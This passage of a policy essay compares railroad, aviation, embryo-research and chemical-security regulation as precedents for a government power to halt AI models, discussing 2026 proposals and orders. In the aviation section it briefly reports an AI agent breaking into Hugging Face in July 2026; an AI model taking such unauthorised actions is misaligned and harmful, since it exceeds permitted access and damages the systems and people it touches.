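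The votes in Congress also count against Kolko. The political scientists Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, analysed the House's votes on railroad bills from 1878 to 1887. In July 1886 the House preferred Reagan's bill to Cullom's milder one by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy supported Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, and it would have lost without them. These members were voting against the railroads' wishes, and the ban on pooling in the final act was a serious defeat for the industry. Kolko's theory also does not easily explain why, in 1911, a commission supposedly serving the railroads refused to let them raise their prices.

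In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin argued nearly the opposite, that the commission had starved the railroads of capital by holding down their rates while wages and prices rose. In his view, they could not promise investors a good return, so they could not build enough track and equipment, and the system broke down in 1917. Longman similarly argues that railroads, unable to raise rates, had to borrow, which passed the cost on to future users. He points out that even Brandeis conceded in 1910 that they needed more money. The large rate increases of 1918 and 1920 also suggest that earlier rates had been too low, though wartime inflation accounts for part of them.

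Martin's critics can point to the 1914 decision, which gave the railroads up to three-fifths of what they sought, and to the commission's 1917 finding that they were prosperous. But profits in a war boom are weak evidence that new track will pay for itself over 30 years. A better objection is that the war would have strained any railroad system. It sent an enormous amount of freight to a few ports, and government agencies made the congestion worse by issuing competing orders to give their own shipments priority. The commission probably discouraged investment, but it is harder to show that it caused the breakdown.

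A third account starts from the fact that neither railroads nor shippers were a single group. Gilligan and colleagues study the rule against charging more for a shorter journey. In their model, each railroad has a monopoly in one town and competes with the others on one long route. It decides how much freight to carry on each to maximise

profit = (long-haul rate × long-haul freight) + (short-haul rate × short-haul freight) − costs

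Without the rule, the short-haul rate is higher. Suppose a railroad charges the town 30 cents per hundred pounds and the city beyond it 20 cents. It can cut the city rate to 15 cents to win business without changing the town's rate. If the law requires equal rates, any cut for the city also reduces revenue from the town's freight, so the railroad has less reason to start a price war. The town's rate falls and, unless competition is already perfect, the city's rate rises.

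After the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, rates fell on short hauls and rose on long ones. Share prices suggested that railroads gained most if they had many local monopolies and had been beyond the reach of farmer-dominated state regulators. Gilligan and colleagues found no sign that the act had helped railroads run cartels. In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), they concluded that Congress had divided the benefits between some railroads and the short-haul shippers. An earlier version with the same title explains that committees could veto proposals and that a bill had to pass two chambers in which different interests were strong.

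Poole and Rosenthal doubt that these interests explain the votes. On the three closest House votes of 1886 and 1887, they correctly classified 91 to 94 percent of members from their general positions on left-right and rural-urban scales. The economic variables that Gilligan and colleagues used correctly classified only 73 to 81 percent. Members from districts with more railroad capital and higher railroad profits were also less likely to vote for the final act, which weakens the claim that railroads favoured the compromise. But Poole and Rosenthal studied only the House, so their results do not show how much the Senate and its committees shaped the bargain. Gilligan and colleagues still offer the best explanation of why the act of 1887 helped both some railroads and some of their customers, but their account does not explain why Congress kept changing the terms over the next 30 years.

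### How the power outgrew its first terms

Railroads could tolerate the commission of 1887 because it was weak. But its limits were set by statute, so any later Congress could amend them. Shippers greatly outnumbered railroad owners, and every freight bill reminded them of what they wanted changed. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the statute in 1897 protected the railroads for nine years, but it also gave politicians such as Adamson and Roosevelt a grievance to campaign on.

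The fixed terms and the party balance survived all this, but they affected who sat on the commission and did not limit the powers Congress could add. The railroads' best protection, the requirement that the commission go to court first, disappeared in 1906. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 relied on the same protection, since the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Congress could remove that requirement by an ordinary amendment, perhaps after an accident involving a model that a judge had refused to block.

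Railroads could not have avoided federal rate control by opposing regulation from the start. The House had been voting on railroad regulation since 1874, and the southern members who carried Reagan's bill did not need the industry's encouragement. The Elkins Act was different because the railroads asked for it and got favourable terms. Three years later, Congress kept the ban on rebates that the railroads had wanted, but brought back the prison sentences and took away the railroads' freedom to set their own rates.

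## American aviation: safety inspection, cancelled contracts and grounded aircraft

American aviation companies in the 1920s wanted federal regulation partly because the public did not trust their planes. According to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, airlines had inadequate aircraft, almost no ground facilities and no liability insurance. No federal official could license a pilot or declare a plane unfit to fly until Congress created both powers in 1926. They eventually passed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei took as his model in June 2026.

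### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Lee thinks this was an exaggeration that Hoover supplied for a congressman's speech, but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules (*Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, 1984). In 1925 a board led by the banker Dwight Morrow recommended that the federal government inspect aircraft and license pilots (Eno Center for Transportation, *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*). Some members of Congress feared that the resulting bill gave the commerce secretary too much power, but it passed the House easily.

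William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer, drafted much of the bill, and the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* credits him with persuading Congress that federal oversight was necessary. He was also general counsel of National Air Transport, a mail carrier he had helped found. In August 1926 he became the first head of the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch, where he enforced the law he had helped write.

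The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* let the secretary certify aircraft and pilots, set traffic rules and investigate accidents. He could suspend a certificate before holding a hearing. The holder then had 20 days to request a public hearing, and the secretary had 20 days to hold it and ten more to decide. If he missed a deadline, the suspension became invalid. This protected the holder less than a court would, because the secretary's own officials ran the hearing and he made the final decision. But he had to hear the other side and decide within about seven weeks, whereas Lutnick's order of June 2026 had no deadline.

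The branch wrote its first rules after many conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers and the armed forces. By January 1930 it had certified 287 types of aircraft, according to the FAA's historical chronology. It also built beacons and radio stations to guide pilots, which the industry could hardly have afforded on its own.

It is hard to tell how much safer all this made flying. The branch counted 390 civil accidents and 153 deaths in the first half of 1928, with only six of the deaths on scheduled flights, but there are no comparable figures from before the law. Flying could also become safer without licensing. Twelve of the Post Office's first 40 pilots died in crashes in 1919 and 1920, but its pilots had no fatal accidents in 1922. Public confidence grew, and by 1936 domestic airlines were carrying more than a million passengers a year. Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight of 1927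 and much better aircraft probably contributed as much to this as the inspectors did.

On 31 March 1931 a Fokker F-10A lost a wing over Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including the famous football coach Knute Rockne. Investigators concluded that moisture had made the wooden wing separate, according to Aviation Week's *Groundings of U.S. Commercial Transports Are Rare*. On 4 May the branch took the model out of passenger service. The branch had kept its accident findings secret until public interest in the crash forced it to stop, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*.

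Most of the grounded planes eventually flew again, but passengers no longer trusted them and the branch required expensive inspections. Time's *Transport* column reported in 1938 that Fokker's plant had never recovered. The officials had found a real defect and the halt was temporary, but it still helped destroy the product. An AI developer could suffer similar damage from a justified halt, even if officials lifted it within weeks.

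### The cancelled air mail contracts

Carrying passengers was not yet profitable, so airlines depended on contracts to fly the mail. From June 1926 the Post Office paid them by weight. One carrier mailed Christmas cards that cost it nine cents each and earned it 18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008). Walter Folger Brown, President Hoover's postmaster general from 1929, wanted to turn about 45 mostly small companies into a stable industry. He drafted what became the Watres Act of April 1930, which paid airlines for the space they made available, whether or not mail filled it. This favoured companies with large aircraft. The act also gave Brown very broad control over routes, mergers, bidding conditions and pay.

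In May 1930 Brown began meeting with the large airlines to divide up the routes. MacCracken, now back in private practice, chaired the meetings. Airlines belonging to three holding companies ended up with 24 of the 27 contracts. Eastern Air Transport won the route from New York to Washington although a smaller airline had bid a third as much.

Brown's policy had benefits for the public. The cost of air mail fell from $1.10 a mile in 1929 to 54 cents in 1933, and airlines bought bigger planes. The law professor Sitaraman (2025) told a Senate committee that airlines were losing money in the Depression and needed to consolidate to survive. But Brown had used his own discretion to favour the large airlines, so they had little protection once a different party controlled the Post Office.

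The Democrats won the 1932 election, and the next year a Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama began to investigate the contracts. On 9 February 1934 the new postmaster general, James Farley, cancelled every domestic air mail contract with ten days' notice. He accused the airlines of colluding with Brown to avoid competitive bidding. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Army Air Corps to carry the mail.

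The corps was not ready to fly the mail. Its chief, Benjamin Foulois, later wrote that when an official asked how long he would need, he "answered casually" that it might take a week or ten days. He learned too late that the official was counting from that moment. Most of his 250 pilots were lieutenants with less than two years' experience, and only 31 had flown more than 50 hours at night. Three airmen died in training accidents before the service began. On 10 March, after the tenth death, Roosevelt ordered the corps to cut back its flights. By the time it stopped on 1 June, it had suffered 66 crashes and 12 deaths.

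Those deaths caused a national scandal, though flying was dangerous for everyone in 1934. The corps lost 54 people in flying accidents that year, compared with 46 the year before. Two airline crashes in February and March killed 12 people but attracted much less attention.

In April Farley asked for new bids and barred the companies whose contracts he had cancelled. Some got round the ban by changing their names. American Airways became American Airlines, and Transcontinental and Western Air added "Inc." United did not need a new name, because its subsidiaries had held the old contracts. A few newcomers, such as Delta and Braniff, won routes, but the big airlines again received most of the business.

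Congress imposed more lasting conditions in the Air Mail Act of June 1934:

- Contracts ran for one year at first, and the government could then extend them indefinitely.
- The Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, set the rates of pay. It could end an extended contract after 60 days' notice and a hearing.
- Mail carriers had to give up their interests in other aviation businesses by the end of the year, which broke up the holding companies.
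- They could not employ as a manager anyone who had joined an unlawful scheme to prevent bidding.

Farley had a legitimate reason to reopen the contracts, since Brown had passed over lower bids and divided the routes in meetings with the winners. The cancellation was therefore not simply hostile use. But Roosevelt's administration was careless to cancel every contract before it knew whether the army could carry the mail. The large airlines had also made themselves vulnerable by relying on Brown's favour, because Farley would have had no collusion to cite if they had won their routes in open bidding.

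The airlines' lawsuits lasted until 1942, too late for a court to do much about the business they had lost in 1934. The industry recovered, and Johnson (2011), in *Taking Off*, concludes that the uproar had little long-term effect on it.

### The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938

After 1934 the airlines wanted a regulator that the White House could not easily direct. Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada had proposed an independent commission in March 1934, while the army was still flying the mail, but Roosevelt preferred to give the job to the Interstate Commerce Commission. In January 1936 the airlines formed their own trade association, and its president, Edgar Gorrell, lobbied effectively for a new law.

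A crash in Missouri in May 1935 helped their cause. It killed five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the Aeronautics Branch was now called, blamed the weather forecasters, the pilot and the airline's ground staff, but a Senate committee blamed faulty navigation aids, which the bureau ran. Congress concluded that the bureau was reluctant to find fault with its own procedures and too close to the airlines and manufacturers to be objective.

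In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without a cause specified in the statute. As the law then stood, Congress could help keep an aviation commission independent by giving its members the same protection. Roosevelt accepted a separate agency early in 1938, by which time Congress had considered more than 30 bills on the subject.

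The *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* put a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority in charge of safety rules and the economics of the industry. Its members served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for cause. He could dismiss at will the administrator who ran the airways. A separate three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents. Time's *Transport* (1938) reported that McCarran had wanted to keep aviation well outside the White House's control, but Congress had kept most of the features the administration supported.

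An airline now needed a certificate for each route. The Authority granted or refused it after a hearing, and the airline could challenge most decisions in court. In a 1948 opinion by Justice Jackson, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review decisions on overseas routes, because those also needed the president's approval.

The new law suited the established airlines. They received certificates for the routes they already flew, and the regulator could keep out competitors, with the results Stigler later described. The law also made it much harder for another postmaster general to suddenly cancel their contracts. Passengers paid for that security, since airlines did not have to compete on fares or against new rivals until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

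Accident investigation lost its independence much sooner. In 1940 Roosevelt reorganised the agency, ending the Air Safety Board after less than two years. The five-member body, now the Civil Aeronautics Board, took over investigating crashes, so the officials who wrote the safety rules once again judged whether those rules had contributed to an accident. Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board in the 1960s but did not make it fully independent of the Transportation Department until 1974.

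### The Boeing 737 MAX

American officials have relied on manufacturers' employees since federal certification began. The 1926 act let the commerce secretary accept their reports on an aircraft, and in 1933 the Aeronautics Branch began letting engine makers run their own endurance tests. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Relying on manufacturers' employees saves public money and draws on the people who know the aircraft best, but their careers depend on the company that wants the certificate.

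The MAX had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it. A House committee published the estimate a year later.

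On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators then acted in this order:

| Date | Who grounded the MAX | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia | Told other regulators that the plane was airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others | Said it had no basis for a grounding |
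| 13 March | Canada, then the United States a few hours later | Grounded the plane, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site |

The FAA defended the delay by saying that it acted on data. A company that fears arbitrary orders would want its regulator to do the same, and the new evidence did link the two crashes. But foreign regulators, who had less information about the MAX than the FAA did, thought two similar crashes of a new model in under five months were reason enough to ground it. The FAA also had its own estimate from December. By waiting for proof that the crashes had the same cause, it exposed passengers to the risk of a third.

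*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the Boeing crashes to excessive reliance on the manufacturer. Managers often put Boeing's timetable first and overruled technical experts who raised concerns. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Vasile's *Inside the Airline Industry's Deregulation Wish List* (2025) reports that the Justice Department made an agreement with Boeing in May 2025 that helped the company avoid criminal charges over the crashes.

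The FAA had the authority to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. It failed to do so because it had let Boeing do too much of the checking and then trusted the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that AI auditors must be independent of the companies they examine. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would not have met that standard, because it let a developer pay an evaluator that had certified itself.

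Airlines fly the same aircraft in many countries, so other regulators could protect their own passengers while the FAA hesitated. By 13 March their decisions had left the FAA isolated. An AI developer with customers abroad could face similar pressure if the European Commission used its power to restrict a model. That would help if American officials acted too slowly, but it would not protect the developer if they were too quick to halt a model.

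### What AI lacks

Aircraft inspectors can compare a design with technical standards that manufacturers and regulators share. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) suggests that AI regulators could borrow aviation's practice of thorough documentation and outside validation, but accepts that aviation's technical standards may not apply directly to AI. Even within aviation, *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) finds that traditional certification is inadequate for AI systems because they are opaque and unpredictable. Standard-setters have therefore concentrated on less critical uses, such as planning routes and predicting when parts need maintenance.

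The Aeronautics Branch had few standards in 1926 either, and worked them out with the industry over several years. An AI agency could do the same. Until it had standards, its officials would have to decide case by case what counted as safe, which would give them a great deal of discretion.

Early aviation regulators also had many accidents to learn from. The branch calculated that pilot error caused 43 percent of the 390 accidents in early 1928 and engine failure caused 17 percent. Each crash left wreckage in a known place and usually harmed only the people nearby. Some AI failures are just as visible, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an AI agent in July 2026. But if a model helped someone make a pathogen, investigators might not learn of it until people fell ill, and perhaps not even then.

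The officials who grounded the Fokker and the MAX acted after people had died. A halt power over AI is supposed to prevent the first catastrophe, so officials would have to use it based on tests and predictions. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, which led to an argument about what might have happened. A regulator that waited for the kind of evidence the FAA wanted in 2019 would avoid such arguments, but it might act too late.

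AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to bring independent investigators into the European Union's system for reporting AI incidents, and to separate reporting from liability. American aviation has had a scheme of this kind since 1975. The FAA and NASA offer certain protections to people who voluntarily report dangerous incidents, and by 2001 they had analysed more than 300,000 reports.

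Similar protection might make AI developers more willing to describe their models' flaws, even after Sacks used Anthropic's warnings against the company. A reporting scheme could bar officials from punishing developers for what they disclose, but officials would still need the power to halt a model that a disclosure showed to be dangerous. A developer reporting a serious flaw would therefore never be as safe as a pilot reporting a near miss.

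## British embryo research and the licensing authority that scientists supported

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and then placing the embryo in a woman's womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Doctors wanted to improve the technique through research that destroyed human embryos, and no British law covered such research. In the mid-1980s Parliament came close to banning the research. Scientists responded by supporting a voluntary licensing body and then a statutory one, which has controlled their work since 1991.

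### The threat of a ban

In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and 695 submissions from the public. Its members knew they could not reconcile those who thought an embryo had the moral status of an adult with those who did not. Their July 1984 report proposed a compromise that would let scientists study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new authority. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that time, and until then an embryo can still split into twins.

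Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the report that autumn opposed embryo research altogether. One peer called it "murder in a moral sense". In December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban creating or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. On 15 February 1985 the Commons approved it in principle by 238 votes to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a law based on Warnock's compromise.

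Powell's bill ran out of parliamentary time. Most of the Cabinet had abstained, and The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) explained that the government was not united enough to give it extra time. But Ken Hargreaves, a Conservative MP, introduced the bill again the next year. According to UK Parliament's record, he complained that a minority was using tactics to stop a measure that most MPs wanted.

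### The voluntary licensing body

Scientists had begun to organise before Powell acted. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, quote an internal memo from the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, written soon after the Lords debate of October 1984. The memo mentioned a plan for the council to license embryo research jointly with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, the doctors' professional body. It also reported that Norman Fowler, the social services secretary, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and considering asking both organisations to regulate the field themselves.

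They set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It was later renamed the Interim Licensing Authority, reflecting the expectation that Parliament would replace it. Researchers submitted their projects for approval and followed its ethical guidelines. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, told the Commons in 1990 that scientists could legally try to clone people or create hybrids of humans and animals. He said they had not done so because they were responsible and had voluntarily followed the guidelines.

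But the body could not force anyone to obey it. In *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, an analysis of the law that replaced the body, the legal scholar Montgomery mentions its difficulties with practitioners who were sure they were right and ignored pressure from their peers. Scientists who followed the guidelines therefore had the same reason to want a statute that an AI developer has when its rivals may not hold back.

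Meanwhile scientists lobbied to keep their work legal. A ban would have stopped much of a five-year research programme that Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt had just begun at Cambridge. They contacted MPs and wrote for newspapers. In November 1985 the campaigners formed a group called Progress. They increasingly stressed preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which means testing an IVF embryo for inherited disease before placing it in the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when people considered that it might help eliminate genetic diseases. A briefing that Progress sent to all MPs in January 1988 had 28 lines on preventing handicap and five on treating infertility.

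Powell approved of such testing, which split his supporters. He also challenged scientists to show that they were working on it, and Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure helped bring about the technique. Johnson had taken part in the campaign, but the article draws heavily on archives and the parliamentary record.

### How Parliament voted in 1990

The government decided to legislate but took no position on embryo research. Its bill contained two alternative clauses, one allowing the new authority to license research and the other forbidding it. The Lords chose to allow it. On 23 April 1990 Geoffrey Howe, the leader of the Commons, proposed an amendment restoring the ban so that MPs could make the same choice. He then voted against it, as did Margaret Thatcher and the Labour leader, Neil Kinnock. According to UK Parliament's record, MPs rejected the amendment in a free vote and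 then passed the clause permitting research by 362 votes to 189.

Five days earlier, a London team led by Robert Winston had announced the first pregnancy after preimplantation genetic diagnosis. Winston thought the news had decisively changed opinion in Parliament. It may have helped, but ten of the 11 MPs who spoke for research in February 1985 had already mentioned genetic disease, and their side still lost heavily. A bigger difference was turnout, which rose from 304 MPs in 1985 to 551 in 1990. The 1985 vote was on Powell's private member's bill, and such bills often attract few MPs. Votes against research fell by 49, while votes for it rose by 296. An election had changed the membership in between, so these totals cannot show how many MPs changed their minds. But they suggest that the 1985 vote made opposition to research look much stronger than it was.

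### What the 1990 act required

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* made it illegal to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence could allow anyone to place a human embryo in an animal, or to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appeared, which the act took to happen within 14 days of mixing egg and sperm, not counting time in storage. Doing either carried up to ten years in prison, while unlicensed research that a licence could have allowed carried up to two. A scientist who knowingly or recklessly gave false information to get a licence could also go to prison for two years.

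A new body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), would license both research and IVF clinics. Each research licence covered a specified project, which had to be necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the act, such as treating infertility or understanding the causes of miscarriage. Montgomery notes that these purposes were broad and that Parliament had left most moral disagreements for the authority to settle. The authority could write its own code of practice and give clinics binding directions. Ministers could widen or narrow its licensing powers by regulation.

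The act's first schedule kept the professions from controlling the authority. Its chair and deputy chair could not be doctors or people who had worked with embryos or funded research on them. Between a third and a half of the other members had to come from these groups, which gave the authority expertise but always left a lay majority. The authority was formally separate from the government, but the health secretary appointed every member for a term of up to three years and could remove anyone he considered unfit.

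The act gave licence-holders several chances to contest a decision. A committee that wanted to revoke a licence had to give its reasons and allow the holder 28 days to ask to respond. The holder could then appeal for a full rehearing by members of the authority who had not taken part in the decision. After that, the holder could appeal to the High Court, but only on a point of law. If the committee suspected grounds for revocation and considered the matter urgent, it could suspend a licence immediately for up to three months. It could renew the suspension repeatedly without going to court, so the three-month limit protected holders less than it seemed to.

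### New techniques and a disputed raid

Parliament gradually allowed more kinds of research. In December 2000 MPs voted by 366 to 174 to permit embryo research into treatments for serious diseases. Dickson (2001) reported in *Nature* that the margin surprised scientists. In 2008 a new act let the authority license some embryos that combined human and animal material, again with a 14-day limit.

The authority could handle gene editing without a new law because the 1990 act already covered any research on a human embryo. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate* describes the first application, which Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London made in September 2015. The authority approved it in 2016. Scientists have since used a more precise method, base editing, to study a gene's role in early development.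 They report in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* that the authority licensed their work and that their laboratories underwent regular audits and inspections.

The authority got into much more trouble with IVF clinics. On 15 January 2007 its staff, with police, searched two London clinics run by Mohamed Taranissi, whose success rates were the best in the country. They were investigating claims that he had treated patients without a valid licence. That evening the BBC broadcast an undercover programme about the clinics, and many people suspected collusion. The authority said the timing was a coincidence.

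In June the High Court ruled the searches unlawful after the authority conceded that it had given the magistrates too little evidence to justify the warrants. Progress Educational Trust's *Raids on IVF clinics ruled unlawful* adds that the court rejected a claim that the authority had acted for an improper purpose. The authority agreed to pay most of Taranissi's costs, estimated at £1.2 million, more than a tenth of its annual spending. The Guardian's *Regulator's search of IVF clinic was illegal, says high court* (2007) reported that fertility doctors called for resignations and said the authority had lost the clinics' trust. The authority later dropped its allegations against Taranissi. On this evidence, it used its power incompetently, though the raid looked hostile to some of the people affected.

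Taranissi's clinic won again in 2013, when the High Court held that the authority could not make a new licence condition take effect until all appeals were over, according to WLR Daily's *Regina (Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre and another)* (2013). That protects a clinic from a mistaken order, but it also lets a clinic delay a justified one. The authority also struggles to respond proportionately to violations, according to a discussion paper by the HFEA (2022), because it can change or suspend a licence only if it has grounds to revoke it, or suspects that it has. A law on AI models could avoid the second problem by letting officials impose smaller remedies without first building a case for a halt.

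In 2010 a new coalition government proposed to abolish the authority and divide its work among other health regulators, as part of a wider plan to reduce the number of public bodies. The government dropped the proposal in January 2013 after a public consultation. Licensing would have continued under the proposal, but the episode showed how little protection the authority had against a government that wanted to remove it.

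### The 14-day limit in 2026

Researchers can now keep embryos alive for 14 days, and many want to study later stages. The authority asked the government in 2023 to modernise parts of the law, but PoliticsHome reported that the authority had not received a formal response. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended raising the legal limit from 14 to 30 days. This would let researchers study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for the project, which the authority would enforce as a condition of the licence. Only Parliament can change the legal limit, which is still 14 days.

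### Why the system lasted

The 14-day limit spared the authority from deciding the most divisive question, which was when an embryo deserved full protection. Researchers could check whether they were obeying the law by counting days. But the limit was also easy to accept in 1990, because nobody could yet keep an embryo alive that long in the laboratory. It barely affected research for about 25 years, and once it began to restrict researchers, they sought to extend it. A clear limit on AI models, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of computation, would probably restrict developers much sooner and meet resistance from the start.

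The authority's independence from ministers explains less about why it was not turned against research. The railroad commissioners of 1887 had longer terms than the authority's members and a required balance between parties, yet Congress changed their powers repeatedly. British ministers could have appointed opponents of research to the lay seats or narrowed the authority's powers by regulation. They seem to have had little wish to do either, perhaps because both main parties were divided and preferred to leave the issue to individual conscience.

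The voluntary body probably did more to get the law passed than to keep it stable afterwards. By 1990 MPs could see that researchers had worked under a licensing system for five years, and Clarke used that record to reassure them. Officials also had a working system to copy. The voluntary testing scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 might have given American officials similar experience with AI models, but the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic before agencies had set up the scheme.

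Low commercial and military stakes may have mattered most. Embryo research brought in little money, and no defence ministry wanted to use it for something scientists refused to do. The authority regulated research and IVF clinics under the same act and with the same members, but its costly fights were with a successful clinic that had a business to protect. There were many more clinics than research projects, so disputes with clinics were more likely anyway. Still, the contrast suggests that the authority's calm relations with researchers owed as much to the lack of money involved as to the design of the law. AI developers have far more money at stake than any clinic, and the Pentagon has already tried to punish one for refusing its terms.

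### Permission to continue and a power to stop

The scientists wanted an authority so that they could continue their work. Their research was legal, but they feared that Parliament would soon forbid it. Even a slow or clumsy regulator would have been better for them than the ban in Powell's bill, because a regulator could refuse one project and still approve others. They therefore had less reason than an AI developer to worry about who would run the regulator.

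Anthropic could already release its models in the United States when it asked in June 2026 for a government power to halt dangerous models. A hostile or incompetent agency could leave the company worse off than if Congress had done nothing, although the Commerce Department's order soon showed that inaction carried risks too. If a broad ban like the one Sanders proposes became likely to pass, developers would be in much the same position as the embryo researchers of 1985. They might then support an agency with power over individual models because it would let them keep building the rest.

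## Chemical plant security and a law that expired in 2023

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the largest American chemical companies asked for federal security rules. They had spent heavily on guarding their plants and wanted competitors to do the same. Unlike the British embryo researchers, they did not fear a ban. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) authority over high-risk plants, including the power to shut one down. That authority expired in July 2023, while the industry was asking Congress to renew it.

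### Why the industry wanted federal rules

The American Chemistry Council's 128 member companies made about 90 percent of the country's basic industrial chemicals. In June 2002 the council adopted a security code that every member had to follow. Companies sorted their sites into four tiers by risk, looked for weaknesses and fixed them. Outsiders whom local people trusted, such as police or firefighters, then checked the physical improvements. In *Chemical Facility Security*, the council's testimony to a Senate committee, Durbin (2005) put the cost at over $2 billion and reported that members had assessed all 2,040 of their sites.

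The council had no authority over other companies. A DHS official estimated that about 20 percent of high-risk plants had not taken comparable steps. Their owners saved money by not taking them, but an attack on one of their plants could have damaged the whole industry's reputation. "We know it is rare to hear an industry asking for more government oversight," wrote the council's president, Jack Gerard, in an article quoted in ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005).

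The council also wanted to avoid rules that differed from state to state. It had supported security laws in Maryland and New York, but in 2006 it asked Congress to override state laws unless they were "substantively the same as" the federal one, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Chem Industry Fights State Regulation of Haz-Mat, Security* (2006).

The voluntary code did not always work, even among members. Other testimony from July 2005, published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, described how reporters had found lax or no security at many plants, including several in the council's programme.

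The council did not want officials to judge how a plant made its chemicals. Some advocates wanted the law to promote "inherent safety", which means designing a process to have fewer hazards, for instance by storing less of a toxic chemical or replacing it. Durbin objected that such changes often exchange one risk for another. A plant that stores less may need more truck deliveries through the surrounding neighbourhood. Engineers once considered chlorofluorocarbons inherently safer because of their low fire risk, before anyone understood what they might do to the ozone layer. There was also no agreed way to measure inherent safety. These objections were reasonable, but they also suited the council's members, who would have had to pay for any new process that officials demanded.

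### The law of 2006

Congress failed to agree on a chemical security law for five years. As the 2006 elections approached, members worried that voters would blame them for doing nothing and settled on a page and a half of text in a spending bill, according to the Federal Bar Association (2008). The text, section 550, let the secretary of homeland security decide which plants posed a high risk. Those plants had to assess their weaknesses and submit a security plan for approval. The law excluded some sites, including public water systems, nuclear facilities and plants that the Coast Guard already regulated.

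DHS issued its rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in 2007. They listed more than 300 chemicals, and a plant had to report to the department if it held more than a set amount of any of them. By 2023 officials had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical plants as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

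If a plant broke the rules, the secretary had to explain the deficiencies in writing, offer to discuss them and set a deadline. If the plant still did not comply, the secretary could order it to "cease operation" until it did. The secretary did not have to go to court first or show that an attack was likely.

Congress also limited what officials could demand. The *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations* barred them from rejecting a plan because of "the presence or absence of a particular security measure". They had to judge whether all the measures together met the department's 18 standards for matters such as perimeter security, access control and computer security. A plant without a certain kind of fence might still win approval if its guards and cameras did the same job. Officials also could not make approval depend on using a safer chemical,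 which met the council's main concern.

A similar rule for AI would let an agency reject a developer's safety plan because a model was too easy to misuse, but not because the plan lacked a particular filter. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that monitoring helped compensate for narrow ways of bypassing its model's safeguards. Under such a rule, officials would have had to consider the monitoring and the safeguards together. The rule would do less to restrain a hostile official, who could still find that the plan as a whole fell short.

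The council got much of what it wanted, including secrecy. Durbin had warned that if plants had to write down their weaknesses and the public could read them, the law "would be worse than the status quo". Section 550 protected the records of those weaknesses from disclosure. But Congress did not give the council the preemption of state rules it had asked for. The spending act for fiscal 2008 added a clause that let states keep stricter rules unless they actually conflicted with federal law.

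*Chemical Facility Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2007) noted that the new authority was due to expire three years after enactment. Under Section 550, the department's rules were "interim" and a later law could replace them. The expiry date therefore seems meant more to push Congress to write a fuller law than to prevent abuse.

### Slow reviews and missing records

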